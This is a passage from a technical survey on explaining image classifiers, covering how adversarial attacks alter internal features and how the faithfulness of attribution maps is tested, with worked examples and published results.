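In a small preliminary experiment, researchers attacked a fruit and vegetable classifier built on CLIP's vision transformer, and used linear probes on the transformer's activations to track the attacks. They labelled photographs with concepts such as colours and shapes, and trained a separate probe for each concept in each layer. Then they attacked photographs with a form of projected gradient descent and read the probes after every step.

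Only a few steps of adversarial perturbation made the classifier label a lemon as a tomato. In the last layer, the reading for "ovaloid" fell and the reading for "sphere" rose, but the "sphere" reading didn't change in the first layer or a middle layer. When the target was a banana, the reading for "yellow" stayed the same in all three layers.

The attack seems to have replaced the lemon's shape and left its colour alone when the target was also yellow, but the probes may have been detecting the class instead of the concept. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one for "tomato", which the classifier uses, and one for roundness, which it doesn't. If most round things in the training photographs are tomatoes, a probe for roundness may learn to use both, with a weight of, say, 0.6 on the tomato coordinate and 0.8 on the roundness coordinate. An attack that raises only the tomato coordinate by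 1 then raises the probe's output by 0.6, although the roundness coordinate hasn't changed.

The result for "yellow" doesn't rule this out, because a probe that detected "lemon or banana" would also have stayed high. The researchers themselves were not sure that their probes measured the intended concepts. They noted, for instance, that "pulp" was nearly equivalent to "orange or lemon" in their data. Photographs in which class and concept come apart, such as green lemons, would make a better test. (People can also manipulate a probe through its training examples, as *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) demonstrates.)

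Even a probe that measures the right concept doesn't show that the classifier uses it. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack on models that predict both concepts and a class. If a step would change a concept prediction, the attack cancels or reverses the changes to the pixels responsible. The attacked images look the same as the originals and get the same concept predictions, but the model assigns them a different class.

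Changing a feature inside the model and watching the output tests more directly whether the model uses that feature. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that only 10–15% of the dictionary features in CLIP's deeper layers are steerable in this way. If an attack changes one of the other features, that change may have little to do with the model's error.

*Concept-SAE* (2025) tries to find which layers an attack disrupts. It measures how far the attack shifts a model's concept scores in each layer, then retrains one layer at a time on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Retraining raised accuracy on attacked images and reduced the shift in concept scores. This is consistent with the shifted concepts causing the errors, but training a layer to resist attacks could improve both measures without one improvement causing the other.

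Probes also need someone to choose the concepts in advance. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) avoids this by comparing 49,152 sparse autoencoder features of a CLIP model on clean and attacked images. It also checks that the autoencoder's reconstructions didn't filter out whatever fooled the model, as other studies of this kind should. The model still misclassified most attacked images when it used the reconstructions.

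#### Reproducing an attack with one direction

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, went further and changed the activations themselves. They attacked five convolutional networks with three gradient-based methods, producing 42,000 attacked images across eight ImageNet classes. The attacks changed activations more in deeper layers, as in the lemon experiment. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity between activations for clean and attacked images fell to about 0.2 under the stronger attacks.

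For one deep layer in each network, they calculated the change in activations, **d** = **h**(x + δ) − **h**(x), and extracted a few main directions from these changes. They then took the clean image's activations and moved them along just one of these directions, **m**:

$$\mathbf{h}(x) + \gamma\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{m})\,\mathbf{m}$$

Here γ sets how much of that component they add. In attacks that made the model classify a pickup truck as a banana, one or two of the three directions raised the "banana" score and lowered the "pickup" score, though more slowly than the full change did. The third direction usually supported the original class.

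A single direction in a deep layer can therefore be sufficient, but we may still not know what it means. When Mikriukov and colleagues looked for concepts in images of fire trucks attacked to resemble taxis, one concept they found was new and had no clear interpretation. The directions also depended mostly on the target, so attacks towards "taxi" had similar directions whether the original photograph showed a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. This is unsurprising near the output, where the directions that raise a score depend largely on the weights leading to it. Such a direction reflects how the network computes "taxi" and gives little information about the photograph.

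### Attacks that people can describe

Another approach is to prevent the attacker from using noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made perturbations with BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images. Instead of changing pixels, they changed the generator's internal activations by an amount δ and pasted the resulting patch into photographs. The patch covered a sixteenth of the picture. They chose δ to minimise

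$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big] + L_{\text{reg}}$$

where A pastes the patch into photograph *x* at location *l* after a random transformation *t*, C is the classifier, and L is low when C is confident in the target class. Averaging over photographs, transformations and locations forces the patch to work in general, so it can't rely on a quirk of one image. The term L_reg penalises fine-grained patterns. In some experiments it also rewards patches that look realistic and resemble some class other than the target.

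The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of seven versions of the method, Casper and colleagues collected 250 patches that the network did not assign to the target class when given them alone. Patches optimised pixel by pixel with no such restrictions were the least effective. As a baseline, the researchers pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class, which gave an average confidence in that class of only 0.0024.

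The patches also worked in the physical world. The researchers made 100 more, printed the best ten and photographed each beside nine objects. The model's average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so some patches worked well and others hardly at all.

#### Does the description predict new errors?

A person may describe a patch as "colourful balls" when the network is responding to a faint pattern within the balls. To test their descriptions, Casper and colleagues replaced the patches with natural objects. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into photographs of bees, because the patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. In one case, the network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. The traffic light photograph contains no optimised pattern, so this is good evidence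 that the visible feature matters.

Patches trained to make a model classify bees as flies looked different from those trained to make it classify traffic lights as flies, so the features that favour "fly" seem to depend on what else is in the picture. A two-by-two experiment, testing each kind of patch on both bees and traffic lights, would measure this interaction.

The experiment with pasted objects was only a proof of concept. A person chose the objects and could try up to ten pictures for most of the attacks. The published averages for each attack cover only the six photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object worked best, so they overstate the typical effect. A stronger test would fix the description in advance and compare the chosen object with random objects on all 50 photographs.

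More recent attacks can fool a classifier with changes that a person easily recognises. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) do this by generating new images of the same object with changes in pose, viewpoint or background. If several of these change together, a person still can't tell which one caused the error.

#### Limiting the change inside the network

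Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, kept the perturbation invisible but restricted how it could affect the classifier's intermediate layers. They suspected that ordinary attacks succeed partly because small changes grow as they pass through the layers. Let M be the score of the original class minus the highest other score, and let T be a negative target for M. They look for an image x′ that minimises

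$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l}\big\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

where C^(l) is the output of layer *l*. The first term makes the classifier change its answer. The last term keeps the pixels close to the original, as in an ordinary attack, and the middle one keeps the chosen layers close to their original activations.

The resulting changes were mostly on objects, not the background. To turn them into a map, Elliott and colleagues squared the change at each pixel and blurred the result. Boxes drawn from these maps missed the object in 43% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 46% without the middle term and 44% for the best existing method. In a test of whether the map's highest point falls on the object, the middle term raised the success rate from 81.2% to 85.1%, but the best existing method reached 88.0%.

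These scores measure where the changes fall. Unlike the traffic-light experiment, they don't test whether the maps predict new errors. Squaring also discards the sign of each change. A map that highlights children near a tricycle is correct if the classifier uses children as evidence for "tricycle", but Elliott and colleagues list such a map as a failure, along with one that highlights people in front of a mountain.

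### Feature accentuation

Feature accentuation exaggerates whatever a unit responds to in a photograph until a person can see it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for an image *x* that maximises

$$f\big(\tau(x)\big) - \lambda\,\big\|h_l(\tau(x)) - h_l(\tau(x_0))\big\|$$

where f is the activation of the chosen unit, direction or logit, and h_l is the output of a layer *l*. The symbol τ stands for random crops and added noise, with 16 versions in each step. Both images go through the same τ, so the comparison between them stays fair.

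An attack usually changes the pixels as little as possible to get a different answer, whereas accentuation aims for a stronger response and lets the pixels change visibly, as long as an early layer still processes the image in a similar way. Accentuation also optimises the image's frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which makes fine-grained noise easier to control. Penalising changes in an early layer tends to make existing details more pronounced. Penalising changes to the pixels instead gives faint patterns spread over the whole image, much like an attack, and penalising changes in a late layer lets unrelated objects appear.

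Accentuation can help explain a model's mistakes. When a network labelled a picture of archery equipment as a chainsaw, accentuation suggested that it had treated the orange-tipped arrows as the handle and their grey shafts as the blade. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but recolouring the arrows in the original photograph could test it.

Accentuation can also add a feature that the original photograph lacks. Accentuating the "school bus" logit on a photograph of an iguana produces parts of a school bus, even though the iguana strongly inhibits that logit. But a photograph that already shows a feature at full strength hardly changes. So the amount of change doesn't measure how much of the feature was present. *Feature Accentuation* therefore hides the changes wherever an attribution map gives the original photograph a low value, using one scale for all images. The explanation then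 has the same weaknesses as the attribution map.

To check that the network processes accentuated images normally, the paper correlates their activations with those of natural photographs of the same class and averages the correlations over all layers. Accentuated images correlated more strongly with natural photographs than the natural photographs did with one another. Images that earlier methods built from noise did worse on this measure. The result shows that accentuated images resemble typical members of the class, but not that the network responded to the same details in the original photograph.

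The paper also tested whether accentuation helps people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw an unusual image that activated a unit strongly, then chose which of two similar images would also activate it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and participants were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top-activating photographs, and 58.4% with accentuated images. The measured benefit is small, and the paper's report that accentuation was significantly better (p = 0.021) is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 percentage points for each figure.

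### Why are the gradients of robust models readable?

Adversarial training makes perturbations look more meaningful without any of these restrictions. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers align well with what people see in an image. Engstrom and colleagues found that year that recognisable pictures of what these networks detect internally were much easier to make.

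A linear model shows one reason for this. Suppose that pixel *i* is, on average, μᵢ above its overall mean for dogs and μᵢ below it for cats, and that the model weights it by wᵢ. An attacker who can change every pixel by ε lowers the score for the correct class by ε|wᵢ| through each pixel. The average score under attack is then

$$\sum_i \big(w_i\mu_i - \varepsilon|w_i|\big)$$

In the previous section's example, μᵢ was 0.01 and the attacker changed each pixel value by 0.02. A weight of 1 on such a pixel raises the correct class's score by 0.01 on average, but the attack lowers it by 0.02, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. If μᵢ is 0.3, the weight raises the score by more than the attack lowers it, so training keeps the weight. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so after adversarial training it shows only large differences between the classes, which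 are the ones people can see.

The gradients of ordinary models may also contain parts that don't affect classification. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds g's gradient to each logit's gradient. The paper argues that adversarial training prevents such manipulation because the attacks used in training follow the model's gradients. But it can't prevent the manipulation in this example that way, because those attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which g doesn't affect. Adversarial training mainly discourages slopes in the loss that continue for about as far as an attacker can move the input.

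Recent work supports the link between robustness and readable gradients, but also shows its limits. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a face-recognition model. In adversarially trained models, the gradients used in these attacks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, and more robust models generally had more recognisable gradients. The paper suggests that these models concentrate their gradients on the parts of an image relevant to the task.

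In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise for a standard network and for one that classified 43% of attacked images correctly. Dogs and horses were recognisable for a network with 60% accuracy on attacked images, and deer were too for one with 71%. Most classes were unrecognisable even for the most robust networks.

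This experiment is a harsh test of readability because the procedure stops as soon as the network is confident. In the least robust networks, the final image looked like noise mainly because it had hardly changed from the noise it started as. The change itself could have had some structure that the final image hid. The results of Salvatore and colleagues therefore show how small a change is enough to make an ordinary network confident, but not what its features look like.

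A readable gradient from a robust model is also weak evidence about an ordinary one. In the linear example, adversarial training removed the weights on the faint differences. If the ordinary model relies on those differences, a picture made with the robust model will leave them out. This matters for methods that use a robust network to make their explanations look natural. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for instance, uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to define which changes to an image count as small, so that its edits are meaningful to people. If such an edit gives a dog a cat's ears, the ears may be there because using the robust network favoured a visible change. Testing whether the ordinary classifier relies on ears would require altering them in real photographs and measuring its output.

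## How is the faithfulness of an attribution tested?

Most tests of an attribution map alter the image, measure the change in the model's output and compare that change with what the map predicts. Nobody knows the true attributions for a photograph, so the result depends on what we expect the map to predict.

Sarpong and Commey list several meanings of "faithful" that are not equivalent. Under one, a faithful map gives the highest values to the features whose removal changes the output most. Under another, the attributions only have to add up to the difference from the baseline. For a third, they cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who distinguish faithfulness to the model from plausibility, or how well an explanation fits what people expect.

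The first two meanings already conflict on the artificial units. In the table, the starting input is a red vertical edge (r = v = 1), and removing a feature means setting it to zero. The last column is explained below.

| Unit | Nothing removed | Redness removed | Verticality removed | Both removed | Integrated gradients | Lowest-error map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
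| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.33, −0.67) |

Removing one feature leaves an output of 0.5 in the averaging unit A, 0 in the conjunctive unit C and 1 in the redundant unit R, although integrated gradients score the features equally in all three. Gradient times input gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) for A, (1, 1) for C and (0, 0) for R, which match the effect of every single removal in these units. But its scores don't add up to the output for C or R, while those of integrated gradients do. Gradient times input is therefore faithful if faithfulness means matching the effects of single removals, but not if it means adding up to the output, and the reverse is true of integrated gradients.

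In the opposed unit D, removing verticality raises the output from 0 to 1. Both methods give verticality zero. (This follows the usual software convention that a ReLU's derivative at zero is zero.)

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proposed a score called *infidelity*, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of removals. Let *I* be the amount subtracted from each input and φ the list of attributions. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction:

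$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose we remove redness, verticality or both, with equal probability. Integrated gradients then have an infidelity of 0 for A, 0.17 for C, 0.17 for R and 0.33 for D. The nonzero scores show that something is wrong with the last three maps, but they don't distinguish conjunction from redundancy.

Yeh and colleagues also derived the map with the lowest possible infidelity, which is a least-squares fit:

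$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[II^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

The last column of the table gives this map for each unit. The map differs across all four units, and verticality has a negative value in D. An infidelity of 0.11 remains for C, R and D because their features interact, so no pair of separate numbers can predict all three removals.

Infidelity depends as much on which features we remove as on the attribution map. If we only removed both features together, integrated gradients would have an infidelity of zero for all four units.

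### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests for images are *deletion* and *insertion*, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. Deletion replaces pixels with a fill, such as black, starting with the pixels that have the highest attribution. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

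$$\mathrm{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}\big)$$

where *N* is the number of pixels, and *k* is the number that deletion has replaced or insertion has restored. The output f is usually the probability of the predicted class. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

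The artificial units have two features, so each curve has two steps:

| Unit | Order | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | either | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | either | 0 | 0.5 |
| R | either | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | redness first | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | verticality first | 0.5 | 0 |

For A, C and R, every map gets the same score, however inaccurate its values are, because the score depends only on the order of the features and these units treat both features alike. Scores differ between the units because the units combine their features differently, so we can't compare explanations of two models by comparing their deletion scores.

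The shape of a curve can suggest an interaction. C's output collapses when the first feature is removed, while R's collapses only when the last one is. In a photograph, though, an early collapse could also mean that one patch contained all the evidence.

For D, both scores correctly favour a map that ranks redness above verticality. But when the features are deleted in that order, the output stays at 0 throughout, so the deletion curve doesn't show that verticality suppresses the output. The insertion curve does, because the output rises to 1 when redness is added and falls back to 0 when verticality is added. Averaging the curve into one score hides this fall.

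A related test removes the highest-ranked regions first in one run and the lowest-ranked regions first in another, and tracks the model's accuracy over many images. Removing the lowest-ranked feature first would take verticality out of D and raise its output to 1. But such a rise doesn't change accuracy when the model already classifies the image correctly.

Schinagl and colleagues also report how often the model becomes more confident when regions with low attribution are darkened. They darken these regions by multiplying the image by the attribution map, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With maps from TIS, a method that removes sets of patches from a vision transformer, confidence rose in 46% of images. The darkened regions may have contained evidence against the class, but darkening an image can also change the output for other reasons.

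### Masked images are unlike the training images

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with black squares doesn't resemble anything in the model's training data. If the output falls, the squares themselves may be the cause, rather than the loss of what they cover.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this happens often in convolutional networks. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left them out of the input for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A transformer can process any set of patches because each one carries its own position, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels.

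With parts of a flatworm photograph removed, the ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing. The transformer classified it as a flatworm or, in one case, a sea slug. Over many images with half of the patches removed at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

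The main comparison shows that the usual way of masking an image is unreliable for a standard ResNet. But it changes both the architecture and the way of removing patches, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Jain and colleagues then tested how this affects evaluation. They used LIME, which hides random sets of image regions and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For each network, they compared its own LIME map with one from a network of the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random map. They removed the top-ranked regions of each map and checked how soon the prediction changed.

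On the ResNet-50, all four maps changed the prediction at roughly the same rate, so the test didn't distinguish a map of this network from a random one. On the transformer, its own map worked best, followed by the map from its twin. The ResNet's map and the random map had little effect.

The LIME maps also depended on the fill. Jain and colleagues made maps for the ResNet with eight fill colours, and the top regions agreed between colours only slightly more than those of random maps did.

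### Can a better fill solve the problem?

A fill should remove the information in a region without making the image unusual for the model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested the common fills on both properties. They measured information removal by how far the class scores fell, and unusualness by how far the altered image's activations lay from those of the nearest ordinary image. Fills that removed more information also pushed images further from ordinary ones, and none did well on both measures. Using a generative model to paint in something realistic didn't solve the problem either.

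A realistic fill can also restore what the test was supposed to remove, such as the red of a telephone box. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers blurring and generative filling good candidates but notes that both involve further choices that affect the result.

Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for the model under test. They optimise an image until all the activations in the model's second-to-last layer are close to zero, so the class scores are little more than the biases. They report that this fill improves on the usual trade-off, but users have to make a new one for each model.

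*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposes layer masking, which applies the mask inside the network. A ResNet-50's predictions degraded much less with this method than with black or grey patches.

### Training on masked images

Another response is to train the model on masked images so that they are no longer unusual. When Jain and colleagues retrained their networks on images with a random half of the patches removed, the ResNet's predictions became much more stable, while the transformer behaved much as before. *Towards Improved Input Masking* finds a similar benefit from adding grey patches during training, but calls this only a partial solution.

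A deletion test can still produce images that are unusual for the retrained model, because it hides the patches that matter most rather than a random set. If training hides a random half of an image's 196 patches, it will hide any particular 20 together in fewer than one image in a million.

Some developers build masking into training from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct text in which random words are hidden. They argue that the model learns to represent missing information, so removing a word no longer produces an unfamiliar input. This is the developers' own claim and concerns text. Retraining an image classifier this way would also produce a new classifier, and the attributions would explain that one instead of the original.

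#### ROAR and ROAD

Hooker and colleagues' method ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) uses retraining as the test itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset.
2. Remove the top-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, from every image.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
4. Compare this with a model trained on images that lost 30% of their pixels at random.

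If the map highlights important pixels, accuracy should fall further than when random pixels are removed. The new model was trained on images with such gaps, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the fall. A companion test, KAR, keeps only the top-ranked pixels and measures how well a new model can learn from them. Both tests take a lot of computation because a new model must be trained for every method and every share of pixels.

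ROAR measures whether the removed pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks, not whether the original model used them. If red edges were always vertical in the training data, a model could rely entirely on redness, but removing redness would not lower the accuracy ROAR measures, because a new model trained on the altered images could use verticality.

Retraining also hides the kind of interaction. Suppose the four edges are equally common and we train a model to predict whether C is active. With both features, the model can be right every time, but without colour its accuracy is at most 75%. The limit is also 75% for R and D, whichever feature we remove, so ROAR gives the same result for conjunction, redundancy and suppression.

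The shape of the removed region can also reveal information. If the map outlines a bird accurately, the altered image contains a bird-shaped hole, from which a new model can still learn to recognise birds. ROAD, a successor, needs less computation because it involves no retraining. It tries to blur such outlines by filling each missing pixel with an average of its neighbours plus a little noise.

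### How rankings change with the fill and the metric

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 using over 2,000 ImageNet images. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, and they saw the same instability in a vision transformer.

They also prove that the problem exists in linear models. When deletion sets inputs to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which covers one region at a time) and RISE (which averages over many random masks) get the best deletion scores. When deletion adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best.

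For example, suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting an input to zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so x₂ matters more by this measure. But shifting x₁ by a fixed amount changes the output three times as much as shifting x₂ by the same amount. The noise is added without regard to the input's value, so only the weights determine which input matters more.

Insertion rankings were steadier across 11 fills, but, worryingly, this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images far from ordinary ones. Insertion begins with an image made only of the fill, and Picard and colleagues conclude that it favours whichever method makes the image look normal again soonest. The model also confidently predicted some class for most of the fills, so the starting image isn't neutral.

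Schinagl and colleagues provide more recent numbers. Their method, AHA, is a network trained to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. They compared it with TIS and with MDA, which searches for the best order of patches separately for each image. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on the vision transformer ViT-B/32:

| Fill | TIS | MDA | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
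| black | 0.419 | 0.390 | 0.375 |
| average colour | 0.437 | 0.391 | 0.414 |
| blurred image | 0.462 | 0.409 | 0.465 |

AHA is third with black, second with the average colour and first with blur, although its lead over TIS with blur is tiny.

The choice of protocol can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On a second transformer, ViT-B/16, TIS scored higher than MDA, 0.496 to 0.456, when Schinagl and colleagues averaged over the three fills and used all 50,000 validation images. MDA scored higher, 0.624 to 0.565, under its developers' protocol, which uses blur for insertion and black for deletion on 5,000 images that the model classifies with high confidence.

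Changing the metric has a similar effect. On the same 5,000 images, Schinagl and colleagues used ROAD and also MAS, a score that takes the size of the attributions into account as well as their order:

| Method | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| TIS | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.174 | 0.463 |

MDA ranks first on one score and third on the other. Even deletion and insertion scores can rank the same maps differently. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a better insertion score than AHA (0.627 against 0.591) but a much worse deletion score (0.275 against 0.174).

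Older methods have this problem too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly with one another and that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another.

Another difficulty is that AHA is trained on the deletion metric, so it could in principle lower its score by finding masks that confuse the model, much as an adversarial perturbation does. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge this risk for single pixels and train on larger regions to reduce it. Still, a good deletion score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was trained to achieve it.

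### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in 2018 that don't alter the image. In the first, researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output back to the input, and recompute the attribution map after each step. In the second, they train a new model on data with shuffled labels and compare its maps with the original model's. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

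Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed the first test in these experiments. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods produced maps that looked sharp and convincing but mostly traced the edges in the image. The plain gradient and ordinary Grad-CAM passed.

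The test also reveals a weakness in trained explainers such as AHA. Without optional refinement steps, AHA's network takes only the image and the class as input, so randomising the classifier's weights would not change its maps unless the user retrained the explainer.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model in some way. Replacing C with R would change how the unit works but leave integrated gradients at (0.5, 0.5). A method's maps can therefore change when the weights are randomized, even if the method can't distinguish an "and" from an "or".

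### Images with known relevant parts

Several comparisons in earlier sections used localisation tests, which compare an attribution map with the position of an object. In the *pointing game*, a map passes if its highest value falls inside a box around the object. Other versions measure how much the map overlaps the box. These tests are valid only if the model uses the object, so an accurate map fails if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them.

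Grid localisation, which Wróbel and colleagues used to test DAVE, rests on a safer assumption. Attribution to the water beside the boat counts as correct because the water and the boat are in the same photograph within the grid. But a grid of photographs is an unusual image, and finding suppression does not raise the score.

With synthetic images, researchers can remove part of an object without masking it. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, consists of rendered birds whose classes differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. Software can draw the same bird without its beak, showing ordinary background where a mask would leave a hole. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the edited images resemble those the classifier was trained on. Researchers can then compare the attribution map with how much the class score falls when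 a part is removed.

These reference values still come from removing one part at a time. If a classifier needs either the beak or the tail but not both, as in R, removing just one changes nothing, so both parts get a reference value of zero. Drawing the bird with both parts missing would reveal the redundancy.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know what an attribution should highlight. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and continued training a ViT-B/16 on them. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. AHA's explainer, trained on the original classifier, still highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. After a few refinement steps that used the altered classifier, the map moved towards the circle, although a localisation score would have rated the first map higher.

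### Which tests detect conjunction, redundancy and suppression?

A test can grade a map without identifying how the features interact. The table applies each test to the artificial units:

| Test | Distinguishes C from R | Detects suppression in D |
|---|---|---|
| removing single features | yes | yes |
| deletion or insertion score | no, every map scores the same | partly, by favouring redness first |
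| infidelity of integrated gradients | no, both score 0.17 | yes, as an error in the map |
| ROAR | no | no |
| randomising weights | no | no |
| pointing game or grid | no | no |

Removing single features works best here because we know which two features to remove. It still can't tell R apart from a unit that ignores both features, since each removal leaves the output unchanged in either case. Removing both features together completes the two-by-two experiment and distinguishes the two units. A photograph has thousands of pixels and no list of features, so most of the effort goes into choosing what to remove together.

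### Do good scores mean that people find a map useful?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether attribution maps help people judge a classifier's answers. They showed 320 people a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation: a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the region that best supports the class), a map from a network that finds the most prominent object, or three similar training photographs of the predicted class.

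A third of the photographs had a correct label, a third had a wrong one, and a third carried an adversarial perturbation. The table gives people's average accuracy in per cent:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another on ImageNet. One of them, the prominent-object map, doesn't use the classifier, so it would fail any test that randomises the classifier's weights. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

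Heatmaps look better when the results include only unperturbed ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold alone was then 80.8% accurate. People who saw only the confidence were 84.8% accurate, and those with heatmaps were about 87% to 89% accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether localisation scores predict how useful a map is. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a map's score and people's accuracy was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for overlap with the box. For all other combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

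The correlations may be low partly because of noise. The team guaranteed only two viewers for each pairing of image and explanation, so the accuracy for a single image is a rough estimate, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But low correlations also make sense for this task, because a heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. The team didn't test deletion or insertion scores.

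In a smaller study with 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. Even for people familiar with the method, the heatmaps apparently weren't more useful than example photographs, although the groups were too small to measure the difference precisely.

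## When do attribution explanations mislead?

An attribution map can mislead people even when it is computed correctly. Earlier sections described maps that miss evidence because of saturation or cancellation, tension that comes only from superposition, and methods whose maps change little when the model's weights are randomised. In most of the failures below, the map does depend on the model, but people draw conclusions from it that it can't support.

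### Suppressor variables

Suppose a model has to recognise an object by how light its surface is, and the lighting varies from photograph to photograph. Let *z* be the lightness of the surface, which depends on the class, and let η be the brightness of the lighting, which doesn't. The model receives the brightness of the object, x₁ = z + η, and the brightness of the wall behind it, x₂ = η. The wall by itself is useless for guessing the class, but subtracting it removes the effect of the lighting:

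$$x_1 - x_2 = (z+\eta) - \eta = z$$

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a *suppressor variable*. It has no relation to the label, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. (This isn't the same as suppression in the earlier sections, which meant evidence that lowers an output, although both can produce negative attributions.)

If z = 1 and η = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1). Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero both give (3, −2), so the wall gets an attribution twice the size of the output.

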